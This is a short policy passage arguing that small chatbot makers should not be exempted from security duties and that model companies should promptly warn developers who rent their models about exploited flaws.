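On balance, the case for exempting small chatbot makers from the security duties is weak, because the harm a chatbot could do depends on what it can access, not on the size of its maker. There is a much stronger case for simplifying the documents and publishing standards earlier. Developers that rent models would also benefit if model companies had to warn them promptly about exploited flaws. A model company would have to send the same warning to many customers, but it would usually know about the attack first, and developers who were warned could switch off the affected feature before their users were harmed.
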